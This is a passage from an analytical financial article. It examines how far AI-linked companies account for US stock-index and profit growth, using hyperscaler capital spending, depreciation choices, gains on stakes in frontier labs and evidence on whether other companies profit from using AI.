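By October the lead had mostly gone. Bianco's basket was 48.68% of the index, up from an estimated 48% or so in November 2025. The index rose about 15% between the two dates, so if both estimates cover the same companies, the basket supplied about 53% of the gain, only slightly more than expected from its size alone. A year is too short to conclude much, but the basket's share of the gain since publication is far below the 78% that Cembalest calculated looking backwards.

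### Would the index have trailed Europe, Japan and China?

Cembalest compared the other American companies' 26% price gain with gains of 33% in Europe, 59% in Japan and 50% in China. The comparison is lopsided because it removes the AI winners from the American index but not from the foreign ones. The European index still includes ASML. Japan's includes Tokyo Electron and Advantest, which make chip-manufacturing and chip-testing equipment, and China's includes Tencent and Alibaba, which develop AI models and run data centres.

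In June Cembalest made this adjustment for emerging markets, charting their shares against American ones with and without the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. He wrote that "just three AI-related stocks" had a large influence on emerging markets' strong performance. Taiwan and South Korea, where the three are based, do not appear in the January table. In September 2026 he listed the "outsized gains" in Korea, Taiwan and Japan among the things he had got wrong or missed.

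Removing AI-linked companies from the European index too could easily erase Europe's lead over the rest of America. If those companies made up a tenth of the index in November 2022 and then roughly doubled in price, the rest of Europe would have gained about 26%, the same as the rest of America. That is plausible if one counts electrical-equipment makers such as Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, as Cembalest does with their American counterparts. Japan's lead would be harder to erase. To bring the rest of Japan down to 26%, companies making up a fifth of its index would have had to rise about 190%, as much as the American basket did. The equivalent figure for China is about 145%.

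The comparison also depends on currency. The January table doesn't show whether the foreign returns are in dollars, and between the two dates the euro rose by more than 10% against the dollar while the yen fell by about as much. Europe's 33% is close to the gain in its main share indices in local currency. If Cembalest used local-currency returns, an American investor in Europe would have earned considerably more than 33%, and the rest of the American market would look worse by comparison.

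### Did AI cause the growth?

None of these tests establishes whether AI caused the basket's gains, which also came from advertising, iPhones and share buybacks. EconoFact checked the claim that AI-related companies had driven stock gains and answered "Yes", but added that the exact degree was difficult to quantify.

Early in the boom, Jessica Rabe of the research firm DataTrek tried to separate the gains due to AI from AI companies' other gains. The San Juan Daily Star reported her view that a handful of big technology companies accounted for the index's entire gain for the year, and that excitement about AI explained about 25% to 50% of those companies' gains. Applying her range to the January table would cut AI's contribution to the index's price growth from 78% to between 20% and 39%. Her estimate is probably too low for the whole period because it predates most of the boom in Nvidia's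 profits and in data-centre spending, but it shows that the gains due to AI can be much smaller than AI companies' total gains.

Another approach is to count only the amount by which the 42 companies outgrew the others. The January figures imply that if the 42 had grown only as fast as the other companies, share prices across the index would have risen 26% instead of about 80%, profits 19% instead of 45%, and capital and research spending 19% instead of 39%. The 42 companies' extra growth therefore accounts for about 67% of the rise in share prices, 58% of the rise in profits and 51% of the rise in spending.

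Even these lower figures probably overstate AI's effect. The calculation assumes that without AI, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet would have grown no faster than the average large American company, but all three had been outgrowing the average for years before ChatGPT. It also counts the recovery from the 2022 slump as an effect of AI. But it leaves out any gains from AI at companies outside the 42, such as makers of chip machinery and businesses that use AI in their own work. A better estimate requires looking at what the 42 companies sell and who pays them.

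## Where do the 42 companies' profits come from?

Part of the basket's profit growth comes from its members selling to one another. When a hyperscaler such as Amazon or Microsoft builds a data centre, much of the money goes to makers of chips, servers, and power and cooling equipment, many of which are also in the basket. The suppliers book their profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. The hyperscalers also earn a lot from advertising, shopping and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet). In 2026, some have also booked huge gains on their stakes in frontier labs, the developers of the most capable AI models.

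### Following a hyperscaler's dollar

Cembalest assumed in January that 45 cents of every dollar a hyperscaler spends on AI goes on GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, and another 15 cents on networking equipment. That leaves 40 cents for everything else, including buildings, electrical gear and cooling. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports a similar breakdown from Alphabet, which told investors in October that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres.

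Nvidia gets the largest part. Cembalest put its share of all revenue from AI accelerators (GPUs and rival AI chips) at 85% in 2023 and an estimated 75% in 2026. If it gets three quarters of the 45 cents, that is about 34 cents of the original dollar. Some of this goes to companies outside the 42, because Nvidia pays TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips and buys memory from Korean companies as well as from Micron. But Nvidia keeps an unusually large part as profit, about 56 cents per dollar of sales in its 2025 financial year.

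Nvidia's share is falling because the hyperscalers increasingly use their own chips, which they say cost 30%-40% less to own and run. Broadcom, which is also in the basket, helps Google design its chips, so this competition partly moves profit from one member to another.

The rest of the dollar goes mostly to companies with lower profit margins, such as the server makers Dell and Super Micro and the basket's six suppliers and installers of power and cooling equipment. The utilities, by contrast, sell electricity, which is a running cost rather than capital spending. A data-centre owner subtracts its power bill from profit immediately, so the utility's gain and the owner's cost fall in the same year.

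Money also flows in the other direction. Amazon (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Oracle, Salesforce and Qualcomm among the companies that had signed new agreements with its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), since its previous results. All five are in the basket. Meta therefore rents computing from a competitor as well as buying chips for its own data centres.

Some of the spending reaches companies outside the basket. The proportion of S&P 500 companies with rising expected profits normally follows a survey of American manufacturers, but Cembalest found in September that it had run well ahead of the survey since the AI spending boom began. He suspected a "powerful trickle-down effect" from the hyperscalers. The evidence is indirect, since something else could have lifted profits over the same period. If he is right, the other companies' profits also depend partly on data-centre construction.

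### How much are the hyperscalers spending?

By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers planned capital spending of $720-740 billion for 2026 as of late October, up from about $640 billion in January. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same October range. The companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and would have to spend another $205-225 billion in the fourth to reach their targets.

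Most of the upward revisions to spending forecasts came by July. Alphabet began the year with a forecast of $175-185 billion, raised it to $180-190 billion before its July results, and then raised it again to $195-205 billion, according to Fitzgerald and StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of the July investor call. Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025, though its total also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late delivery of capacity from other companies, so the cut is weak evidence about demand.

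Estimates from different forecasters are hard to compare because they cover different companies. The $791 billion in Chase's August commentary, *AI's next act doesn't have to choose* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026), covers five companies. The fifth is Oracle, which probably accounts for most of the difference between that figure and the hyperscalers' own plans. The research firm TrendForce counts nine companies, including four Chinese ones, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

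| Date (2026) | Source | Companies | 2026 spending | 2027 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Company plans, from Fitzgerald | 4 hyperscalers | $640 billion or more | |
| July | Company plans, from Fitzgerald | 4 hyperscalers | $720-745 billion | |
| 3 August | Analysts' consensus, from Gupta and Roberts | 4 hyperscalers and Oracle | $791 billion | over $1 trillion |
| 14 October | TrendForce, from Telecompaper | 9 American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
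| 30 October | Company plans, from Fitzgerald | 4 hyperscalers | $720-740 billion | about $1 trillion |

The last 2027 figure is Fitzgerald's own expectation. The companies have given no totals for next year, only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more".

TrendForce's forecast implies growth of 60% in 2027, up from its earlier estimate of 50%. Part of the increase comes from higher prices. The firm expects revenue from AI servers to approach $920 billion in 2027, and EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) attributes this to more expensive components as well as larger shipments. When a memory chip costs more, the hyperscalers' spending and the suppliers' revenue both rise without adding computing power.

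Suppliers also have some assurance of sales in later years. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations. Together these total $1.08 trillion and run past 2031 (Rijo 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is about two years of Alphabet's revenue at its current rate.

### Profit now, cost later

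An invented example shows how this spending affects the index's profits. One company buys $100 billion of equipment from another. The supplier has a 50% profit margin, so it books $50 billion of profit in the year of the sale. The buyer expects the equipment to last five years, so it subtracts $20 billion a year from its profit over that period, a deduction called depreciation.

In the first year, the two companies' combined profit rises by $30 billion, even if the equipment hasn't earned anything yet. In each of the next four years, it is $20 billion lower than it would have been without the purchase. Over all five years, the companies lose $50 billion, the amount the supplier spent making the equipment.

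The table compares this with three other cases. It ignores taxes and assumes that the equipment is worth nothing after five years.

| Effect on combined profit ($ billion) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase, equipment earns nothing | +30 | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Same purchase every year, equipment earns nothing | +30 | +10 | −10 | −30 | −50 |
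| Purchases grow 60% a year, equipment earns nothing | +30 | +28 | +25 | +20 | +11 |
| One purchase, equipment earns $30 billion a year | +60 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Steady spending doesn't keep combined profit up, because the buyer's depreciation accumulates. By the third year, the buyer is recording depreciation on three years' worth of equipment, while the supplier's profit is still $50 billion. Fast-growing spending can offset the depreciation for longer, but if the equipment earns nothing, purchases in this example have to grow by about 55% a year indefinitely to keep the effect on combined profit positive. TrendForce expects spending to grow faster than that, by 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, but no company can keep up such growth for many years.

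To recover what it paid for the equipment, the buyer needs to earn $20 billion a year from it after running costs. The buyer and supplier together need only $10 billion a year to break even, because half of the price was the supplier's profit. AI could therefore be a poor investment for the hyperscalers and still add to the basket's total profits.

If one company owned both businesses, it couldn't report the first-year gain. Accounting rules would make it ignore the internal sale and value the equipment at the $50 billion it cost to make. But the index's profit is the sum of its members' profits, so the seller's whole $50 billion profit counts immediately.

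The effect in the real index is probably weaker for each dollar spent. Few suppliers have margins as high as Nvidia's, much of the profit on memory and chip manufacturing goes to Asian companies outside the index, and buildings last far longer than five years. Still, some of the basket's 153% profit growth came from this delay.

### How long will the equipment last?

Within accounting rules, companies choose how many years to spread the cost of equipment over, and most of the hyperscalers have chosen longer periods as their spending has grown. In 2020, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all assumed that GPUs and networking equipment would last three years. By 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft assumed six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon lengthened its estimate from four years to six, then cut it to five in 2025. Alphabet still assumed six years for servers in October 2026.

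In January Cembalest estimated what would happen if the hyperscalers and Oracle went back to depreciating all the GPUs and networking equipment they had bought since the start of 2023 over three years. They don't disclose this spending separately, so he assumed that AI made up 40% of their capital spending in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025 (less for Amazon). He also assumed that the companies could sell old equipment for 10% of what they paid for it.

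| | Current life (years) | Current yearly depreciation | Depreciation over 3 years | Change in earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 | $10.3 billion | $17.2 billion | −7% |
| Meta | 5.5 | $7.4 billion | $13.6 billion | −7% |
| Microsoft | 6 | $8.4 billion | $16.7 billion | −7% |
| Alphabet | 6 | $8.7 billion | $17.3 billion | −6% |
| Oracle | 6 | $2.5 billion | $5.0 billion | −17% |

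Cembalest puts the fall at 6%-8% for the four hyperscalers, a range that covers both profit margins and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Oracle's fall is much larger because its profits are small relative to its spending.

A 7% fall in profits would be unpleasant but not disastrous. But the estimate is out of date, because it covers only purchases up to 2025. If the four hyperscalers spend the middle of their planned range in 2026 and Cembalest's 2025 proportions still hold, switching to three-year depreciation would add about $39 billion to a full year's depreciation for the 2026 purchases alone, compared with $30 billion for everything the four bought in the previous three years. Profits have grown too, so the percentage fall wouldn't have doubled, but it is probably larger than his table shows.

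Cembalest also gave reasons why chips might stay useful for longer. Nvidia's A100 chips, first sold in 2020, were still busy and profitable after more than two or three years. Owners can move old chips from training models to running them, or sell them in poorer countries. Replacing them is also expensive, because newer chips may need different power and cooling systems. President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China might also support resale prices for similar chips.

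By January, most rental prices had fallen 20%-25% in a year. Smaller cloud companies charged $2.70 an hour for an H100, the A100's successor, in November 2024 and $2.00 in December 2025. But the hyperscalers' average price for an A100 had risen 15%. More recently, Gupta and Roberts wrote in August that old cloud contracts were being replaced at higher prices, which suggests that older equipment has kept its value better than the January figures implied.

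A chip that works for six years may earn more in its early years than in its later ones. If its rental price falls 25% a year, it earns 70% of its six-year revenue in the first three years, but the owner deducts only half of its cost in that time. Early profits then look better than they should, even though the owner was right about how long the chip would last. Deducting the cost over a shorter period would correct this by recording more of the cost earlier, but it wouldn't change the total cost or the cash already paid.

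### Gains on stakes in frontier labs

In the first quarter of 2026, 60% of Alphabet's profits, 51% of Amazon's and 27% of Nvidia's came from "other income", according to Goldman Sachs figures that Cembalest published in June. This is profit from outside a company's main business, such as interest. The unusual part was the rising value of stakes in labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies generally revalue their stakes in an AI lab when it sells new shares at a different price. This can produce a loss as well as a gain, and neither changes how much cash the companies have.

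Alphabet had an even larger gain in the second quarter. Its stakes in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, brought in $99 billion, according to *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技. In the third quarter, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings. That swing of nearly $108 billion was more than two and a half times the $40.6 billion operating profit of its whole business in the third quarter.

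Alphabet's third-quarter operating income rose 30% from a year earlier, but its net income fell 24%, to $26.5 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The investment loss reduced net income by $6.7 billion after tax, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). A year earlier, Alphabet had booked a pre-tax gain of $10.7 billion. Without the loss and the gain, net income would have risen about 24%, assuming both were taxed at the same rate.

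Amazon's results show the same distortion. Its operating income rose from $17.4 billion to $28.1 billion in the third quarter, but its net income fell from $21.2 billion to $20.7 billion, mainly because it had recorded $9.5 billion of gains on its Anthropic investment a year earlier.

Both companies' main businesses grew strongly in the third quarter of 2025 even without paper gains, which is reassuring for anyone who feared that the profits were mostly such gains. But paper gains at the two companies had already reached about $20 billion that quarter, so Cembalest's January figure of 66% for the basket's share of profit growth may include some of them. These gains may also partly explain why his September basket accounted for a smaller share of growth in operating profit than of growth in earnings.

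### Two large customers

OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the hyperscalers' biggest customers. In the first quarter of 2026, large cloud companies had a revenue backlog (contracted sales not yet delivered) of about $2 trillion, and the two labs accounted for about half of it. Cembalest broke down the backlog using data from The Information, a technology news site.

| Backlog ($ billion) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other customers | Labs' share |
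|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 280 | 30 | 317 | 49% |
| Oracle | 300 | | 253 | 54% |
| Google | | 200 | 268 | 43% |
| Amazon | 138 | 100 | 226 | 51% |

A single lab accounts for more than half of Oracle's backlog, and OpenAI accounts for 45% of Microsoft's. Oracle also has the most to lose in the depreciation test.

The backlogs have continued to grow. Google's reached $514 billion in the second quarter. AWS's rose from $496 billion that quarter to $578 billion in the third, according to *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese journalist's account of Amazon's investor call. But these contracts will bring in revenue only if the customers can pay. In January Cembalest called OpenAI "arguably the biggest individual corporate risk" to AI stocks, because it had promised its partners $1.4 trillion, at least 70 times its annual revenue of $10-20 billion.

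However, both labs' revenue was rising very rapidly by June. Their revenue figures are hard to compare, because OpenAI subtracts the 20% share it owes Microsoft, while Anthropic counts all its sales and treats what it owes resellers such as AWS as an expense. Cembalest cited estimates that Anthropic kept 44% of its revenue after the direct cost of serving customers, and OpenAI 42%. But these margins leave out much of the labs' spending on research and training new models, and he considered capital spending and operating margins the bigger questions.

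The labs' commitments have grown quickly too. Before April 2026, Anthropic had contracts for about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity, measured by electricity use. Between April and June it signed up for another 10.8 gigawatts, most of it from Amazon and Google.

Investors have to pay part of the labs' computing bills until the labs earn enough to cover them. By June, Anthropic had announced more than $95 billion of new equity funding in 2026. OpenAI expected positive cash flow in 2029 or 2030, and Anthropic in 2028. Cembalest called these forecasts "speculative, uncertain and subject to revision". Some of the investors are also the labs' suppliers. Amazon, for example, can put money into Anthropic, receive part of it back as cloud revenue, and book a gain when Anthropic's value rises. If investors lost confidence in the labs, the hyperscalers' cloud sales and other income could therefore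 both fall.

Nvidia has argued that such circular funding is a small part of its business. In a November 2025 note to analysts, which Cembalest summarised, it said it had invested $4.7 billion in private companies that year, or 3% of its revenue. It added that those companies got most of their capital from other investors and most of their revenue from other customers. That is a reasonable defence of Nvidia's 2025 sales, but its other income in early 2026 suggests that its stakes in other companies have since become much more important to its profits.

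Losing a lab as a customer wouldn't necessarily leave the data centres idle. The hyperscalers rent out computing for many models, including cheap open models that anyone can download and run. Cembalest reported in June that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $186 to run through a standard set of tests, against $3,700 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though DeepSeek scored lower (44 against 56). If businesses switched to such models, Microsoft and Amazon could still sell them the computing, but might earn less unless lower prices led customers to use far more.

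### Cloud, advertising and retail

The best evidence that the hyperscalers' equipment is earning money comes from their cloud businesses. Combined revenue at the three largest grew 48% in the year to the second quarter. Growth then accelerated at AWS and Google Cloud, the two whose profits are published separately. In the third quarter, AWS revenue rose 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and Google Cloud revenue rose 103%.

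| Third quarter | Revenue, 2025 | Revenue, 2026 | Operating income, 2025 | Operating income, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $33.0 billion | $46.0 billion | $11.4 billion | $17.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $15.2 billion | $30.7 billion | $3.6 billion | $11.1 billion |

Operating income already subtracts depreciation on the equipment in use, and it grew faster than revenue at both. Google Cloud's profit margin rose from 24% to 36%. This matches the case in the invented example where the equipment pays for itself. The main qualifications are that some of the revenue comes from the labs, that depreciating the equipment over three years would reduce the profits, and that equipment not yet in use adds little to depreciation.

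Demand also seems to exceed supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast. He expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Alphabet said in July that a shortage of capacity was limiting its AI and cloud sales, and that it was renting capacity from other companies in the meantime. Executives have a strong incentive to describe demand this way while investors are worried about spending. Amazon's spending exceeded what its operations brought in by $42.4 billion over 12 months. But the growth in revenue and margins supports the executives' claims.

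Some of the demand also comes from companies other than the labs. Amazon reported that the 500 largest American companies by revenue had spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they had a year earlier. But many of them use Bedrock to run Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so its growth still depends partly on the labs.

Meta is harder to judge because it earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and has no cloud business of comparable size. It told investors that its AI system Muse was "very compute-intensive to run", but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse would then become profitable once its revenue sources had grown large enough. For now, Meta's AI spending has to pay off mainly through better advertising, and the growth this brings is difficult to separate from the growth Meta would have had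 anyway.

Advertising and shopping still supply a large part of the other hyperscalers' profits. Google's services business, which includes search and YouTube, had revenue of $96.3 billion in the third quarter, up 11%. Users clicked on its adverts 8% more often, Rijo reported, and each click cost advertisers 4% more. Alphabet credits AI with part of the rise in searches, but it made large profits from search long before ChatGPT. At Amazon, the businesses outside AWS earned $10.3 billion, or 37% of operating income.

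These older businesses contribute much less to growth. Cloud supplied 27% of Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter, but about 80% of the increase from a year earlier. The 80% figure understates cloud's role, because a $3.5 billion European fine had reduced Alphabet's profit in 2025. Without the fine, operating income outside cloud would have fallen slightly, partly because Alphabet counts the cost of some shared AI research there. AWS supplied 63% of Amazon's operating income and 60% of its growth, though a $2.5 billion legal settlement had reduced Amazon's retail profit the year before.

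## Have the other companies in the index gained from AI?

Profits outside the AI supply chain grew quickly in 2026, but there is little evidence yet that companies earned them by using AI. Many seem to have benefited from spending on data centres, or from factors unrelated to AI, such as higher oil prices.

The distinction matters because someone has to pay for AI in the end. If banks, retailers and manufacturers make more money by using it, they will keep buying it, and the 42 companies' sales will depend less on the hyperscalers' building plans. Rising profits at these other companies would also make the index less dependent on the 42.

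Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, goes further in *AI* (2026), a note from June. He wrote that the value of AI companies "rests entirely on the promise" of higher profit margins at other companies. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted his view that the boom's profits were "funded by investors rather than earned from customers". Both statements are too strong, because consumers, start-ups and foreign companies also buy AI, and the hyperscalers pay for much of their equipment with cash from their own businesses. But the labs rely on investors, who will eventually want the money to come from customers instead.

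### Suppliers and users

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's October 2026 analysis divided almost the whole index into suppliers and users of AI. It set each group's profits over the 12 months to March 2023 at 100 and compared them with profits over the latest 12 months. Mon Guide Finance reported the results.

| Group | Companies | Profits (March 2023 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers | 55 | about 410 |
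| Heaviest AI users | 190 | about 125 |
| Medium users | 165 | about 130 |
| Lightest users | 88 | just under 100 |

A rise of 25% in a little over three years is about 7% a year, less than the index's long-run average of roughly 10%. The heaviest users of AI also did slightly worse than the medium users, when they should have done better if using AI were already raising profits a lot.

Both groups did much better than the lightest users, which could mean that AI helped somewhat. But the 12 months to March 2023 were exceptionally good for oil companies, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up prices. If many of the lightest users are oil and materials producers, their profits started from an unusually high level. Growing profits could also have led companies to use more AI, because they could afford it.

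Mon Guide Finance does not give JPMorgan's criteria for measuring AI use, which would help to settle this. The four groups add up to 498 companies, so each company seems to belong to only one. A company that both sells AI and uses it heavily, such as Microsoft, presumably counts as a supplier, so any profit from its own use of AI would count as a supplier's profit.

### Margins and revenue per worker

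Slok's best-known version of the argument is Apollo's October 2026 note *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, which put the payoff for US companies outside technology at "zero". He compared the profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker of the Magnificent Seven with those of the rest of the index, which he calls the S&P 493. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that both measures were rising at the seven and flat at the others.

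Cembalest's basket contains all of the Magnificent Seven and 35 of the S&P 493, including Broadcom, Micron and GE Vernova, so the 493 are not the same as the companies outside the basket. The headline of TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) is therefore wrong about who is profiting. But the overlap strengthens Slok's point about AI users, because the 493's margin was flat even though those 35 companies include some of the boom's biggest winners.

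Profits can grow while margins stay flat. If a company's revenue and costs both grow 7%, so does its profit. Even if profit grew 15% while revenue grew 7%, a 10% margin would rise only to about 10.7%, which would be hard to see on a chart that also shows the Magnificent Seven's margins.

An average can also hide changes that offset each other. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, broke the margins down by sector. Health care margins had halved since 2015, consumer staples had stayed near 6%, and energy and materials had lost most of their gains from 2022-23. He attributed the few real improvements to an ordinary economic recovery. Health care margins began falling well before ChatGPT, so AI didn't cause the decline, but the decline could hide savings from AI in other sectors when the margins are averaged.

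Sectors look weaker in Slok's account than in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Beyond Technology*, which reported that margins improved in eight of the ten sectors outside technology in the first quarter of 2026. Both accounts can be right if the improvement was recent and small compared with the changes of the past decade.

### What companies can measure

In August 2026, Goldman Sachs strategists led by Ben Snider counted the S&P 500 companies that put a number on the benefits of AI during their second-quarter earnings calls. According to Investing.com's *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026), 11% of companies quantified the effect on a particular task, such as coding or customer support. Only 2% quantified the effect on earnings, the same as in the first quarter.

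The 11% and the 2% are both percentages of the whole index, as Open's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet* also reports. They equal about 55 and 10 companies. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) mistakenly presents the 11% as a share of the 2%, which would be about one company.

The strategists then checked whether the companies reporting productivity gains were growing faster. Their median profit growth was 17%, compared with 14% for the others, a difference that Longport and other news services reported as not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that AI has no effect, because profit growth varies so much between companies that a sample of 55 is too small to detect a small difference. If growth rates typically differ from the average by 40 percentage points, the median for 55 companies has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A real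 three-point advantage would be valuable to shareholders, but this test would almost certainly not detect it.

The 2% figure is more informative. Executives have good reason to publicize gains from AI, so if many could point to higher earnings from it, more would probably have done so. But the effect of one tool on a large company's profit is hard to isolate, and some companies may not have tried.

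Goldman's spending figures suggest another explanation, that most companies haven't bought enough AI for it to matter much. Monthly AI spending per employee at the median company rose from $5 in January to $12 in July, according to an index from the payments company Ramp. At July's rate, that is $144 a year, or about three hours' pay for someone who costs an employer $100,000 a year. The top tenth of spenders paid $650 per employee a month, up from $240. Ramp's customers may not resemble the S&P 500, but Goldman estimates that S&P 500 companies also spend little on running AI models, less than 0.5% of revenue.

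If the average company spent the full 0.5% and got back twice as much, its profit margin would rise by only half a percentage point, so Slok's chart could look flat even if AI were an excellent investment.

By the same estimate, this source of demand is still small. S&P 500 companies have combined revenue of roughly $18 trillion a year, and 0.5% of that is about $90 billion. The four hyperscalers plan to spend eight times as much on capital equipment in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the equipment lasts for several years and has other users, but companies in the index could not pay for the build-out at anything near their current spending.

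It is less clear whether that spending is still rising. Slok wrote in October that mainstream companies were pulling back and starting to treat tokens, the units AI providers bill by, as "a cost center that weighs on margins". Goldman's figures show rapid growth, but they end in July. Slok, too, used Ramp's data, to show that companies backed by venture capital were increasing their spending.

About two thirds of companies pay for AI out of existing budgets, most often those for software (18%) and labour (11%). Some of the AI suppliers' new revenue could therefore come at the expense of software companies, including Adobe and Salesforce in the 42-company basket. Investors have feared this, and Cembalest and colleagues note that companies that look vulnerable to AI have lost significant value. But AI's harm to other companies is about as hard to find in reported profits as its benefits. Goldman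 found little sign of harm in software companies' sales, which were growing slightly faster than before, and Cembalest wrote in September that forecasts of their earnings were stable and that their shares had rebounded since March.

### Profits have broadened anyway

Second-quarter results were good for much of the index. Excluding energy companies, which benefited from higher oil prices, the median company's profit was 14% higher than a year earlier. Total profits grew 31%, excluding one-time investment gains. Profits at AI infrastructure companies, including the hyperscalers, grew 54% and made up roughly half of the increase.

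Those figures imply that the other companies' combined profits grew about 22%. Half of 31% is 15.5 percentage points, so the infrastructure companies must have earned about 29% of profits a year earlier (15.5 / 54). The rest earned the other 71% and supplied the remaining 15.5 points. In Cembalest's January table, the companies outside his basket had taken more than three years to grow 19%. The groups aren't identical, but the improvement is too large for that to be the main explanation.

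The journalist Caroline Valetkevitch reports Goldman's estimate of the AI infrastructure companies' contribution to the index's profit growth as a third, not half. Both fractions probably come from dividing the same 15.5 percentage points by different totals. The index's profits grew nearly 52% including investment gains, and 15.5 points is about 30% of that. Counting paper gains on AI labs therefore makes the growth in the companies' ordinary profits look less concentrated than it was.

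Forecasts also point to broader growth. BNY's *A broader foundation for earnings growth* reported analysts' expectations after the first quarter:

| Expected profit growth | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Main beneficiaries of AI capital spending | about 70% | 34% |
| Other companies | 15% | 11% |
| Whole index | 22% | 15% |

The bank concluded that fears about narrow market leadership might be unfounded. The table does imply that the other companies will supply most of the profit growth in 2026. If *w* is the beneficiaries' share of profits in 2025, then 70*w* + 15(1 − *w*) = 22, so *w* is about 13%. The beneficiaries would then supply about 9 of the 22 percentage points of growth, and the other companies about 13, or 60% of the total.

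But a group with 13% of profits is too small to contain the four hyperscalers as well as Nvidia and the other chipmakers, so most or all of the hyperscalers must be among BNY's "other" companies. The 15% growth expected for the "other" companies is weak evidence about retailers or banks, because it includes the profits of Alphabet and Microsoft.

The most direct evidence that companies using AI are gaining from it comes from 22V Research, an investment research firm that tracks a basket of 193 such companies in the S&P 500. In July, Chase reported that analysts expected these companies to earn a net margin of 19.5% over the next 12 months, compared with 16% for the index and 12.5% for the companies outside the basket. Chase added that the AI users' margins were rising faster, which it saw as a possible sign that AI was improving productivity.

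The gap of seven points doesn't measure what AI adds, because software companies and banks had high margins before ChatGPT and are also the kind of company that adopts AI early. If 16% is the average of the two groups weighted by revenue, the users bring in about half of the index's revenue and 61% of its expected profits. A basket that profitable almost certainly includes some of the big technology companies that sell AI. Its membership has also changed, since J.P. Morgan Private Bank's version of the chart had 145 companies in May and 22V added a net 48 in two months. The faster rise in margins is better evidence than the gap, but it would be convincing only if it were measured on a fixed list of companies that excluded the AI suppliers.

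### Why the findings differ

The optimists and the pessimists are mostly measuring different things.

| Source | Companies | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, from Mon Guide Finance | 443 AI users | Reported profits since March 2023 | from just under 0% to +30% |
| Slok | All but the Magnificent Seven | Reported margins | flat |
| Goldman, from Investing.com | Median company, without energy | Reported profits, one year | +14% |
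| BNY | All but the main beneficiaries of AI spending | Expected profits, 2026 | +15% |
| 22V, from Chase | 193 AI users | Expected margins, next 12 months | 19.5% and rising |

The same forecast can give a different impression depending on which companies are left out. When analysts expected the index's profits to grow 14% in 2026, NDTV's *AI Impact On Corporate Growth Seen As Limited Outside Big Tech* reported that growth would be only 7.7% without the technology sector. An earlier note from BNY attributed 8.9 of the 14 percentage points to companies outside the Magnificent Seven, which sounds much healthier. But chipmakers such as Broadcom and Micron are in the technology sector and outside the seven, so their growth raises BNY's figure but is excluded from NDTV's.

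Expected profits are also weaker evidence than reported profits, because analysts who believe in AI may include its benefits in their forecasts before any company has earned them. In 2026 the forecasts were instead too low, as actual growth in the first half was about twice the 14% that analysts had expected. But that doesn't show that analysts underestimated the benefits of using AI, since something else could have raised profits.

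Other companies can also profit from the AI boom without using AI. Cembalest suspects that the hyperscalers' spending has trickled down to other sectors, and he wrote in September that profit growth appeared "highly contingent" on that spending continuing. Shareholders also spend more when they feel richer. Goldman estimates that gains in AI stocks added 0.4 percentage points to American consumer spending growth over the past year, according to Lichtenberg. Some of that money went to retailers, airlines and restaurants. Both kinds of profit make the index look more diversified than it is, because they would probably shrink if AI spending did.

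Changes in tax law also make it harder to tell how much other companies have gained from AI. The One Big Beautiful Bill lets American companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable income immediately. This mostly delays tax rather than reducing it, and reported profits already allow for the tax due later, so the direct effect on them is small. But the deduction encourages companies to buy equipment, which raises the sellers' profits whether or not the equipment has anything to do with AI.

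### Costs first, savings passed on

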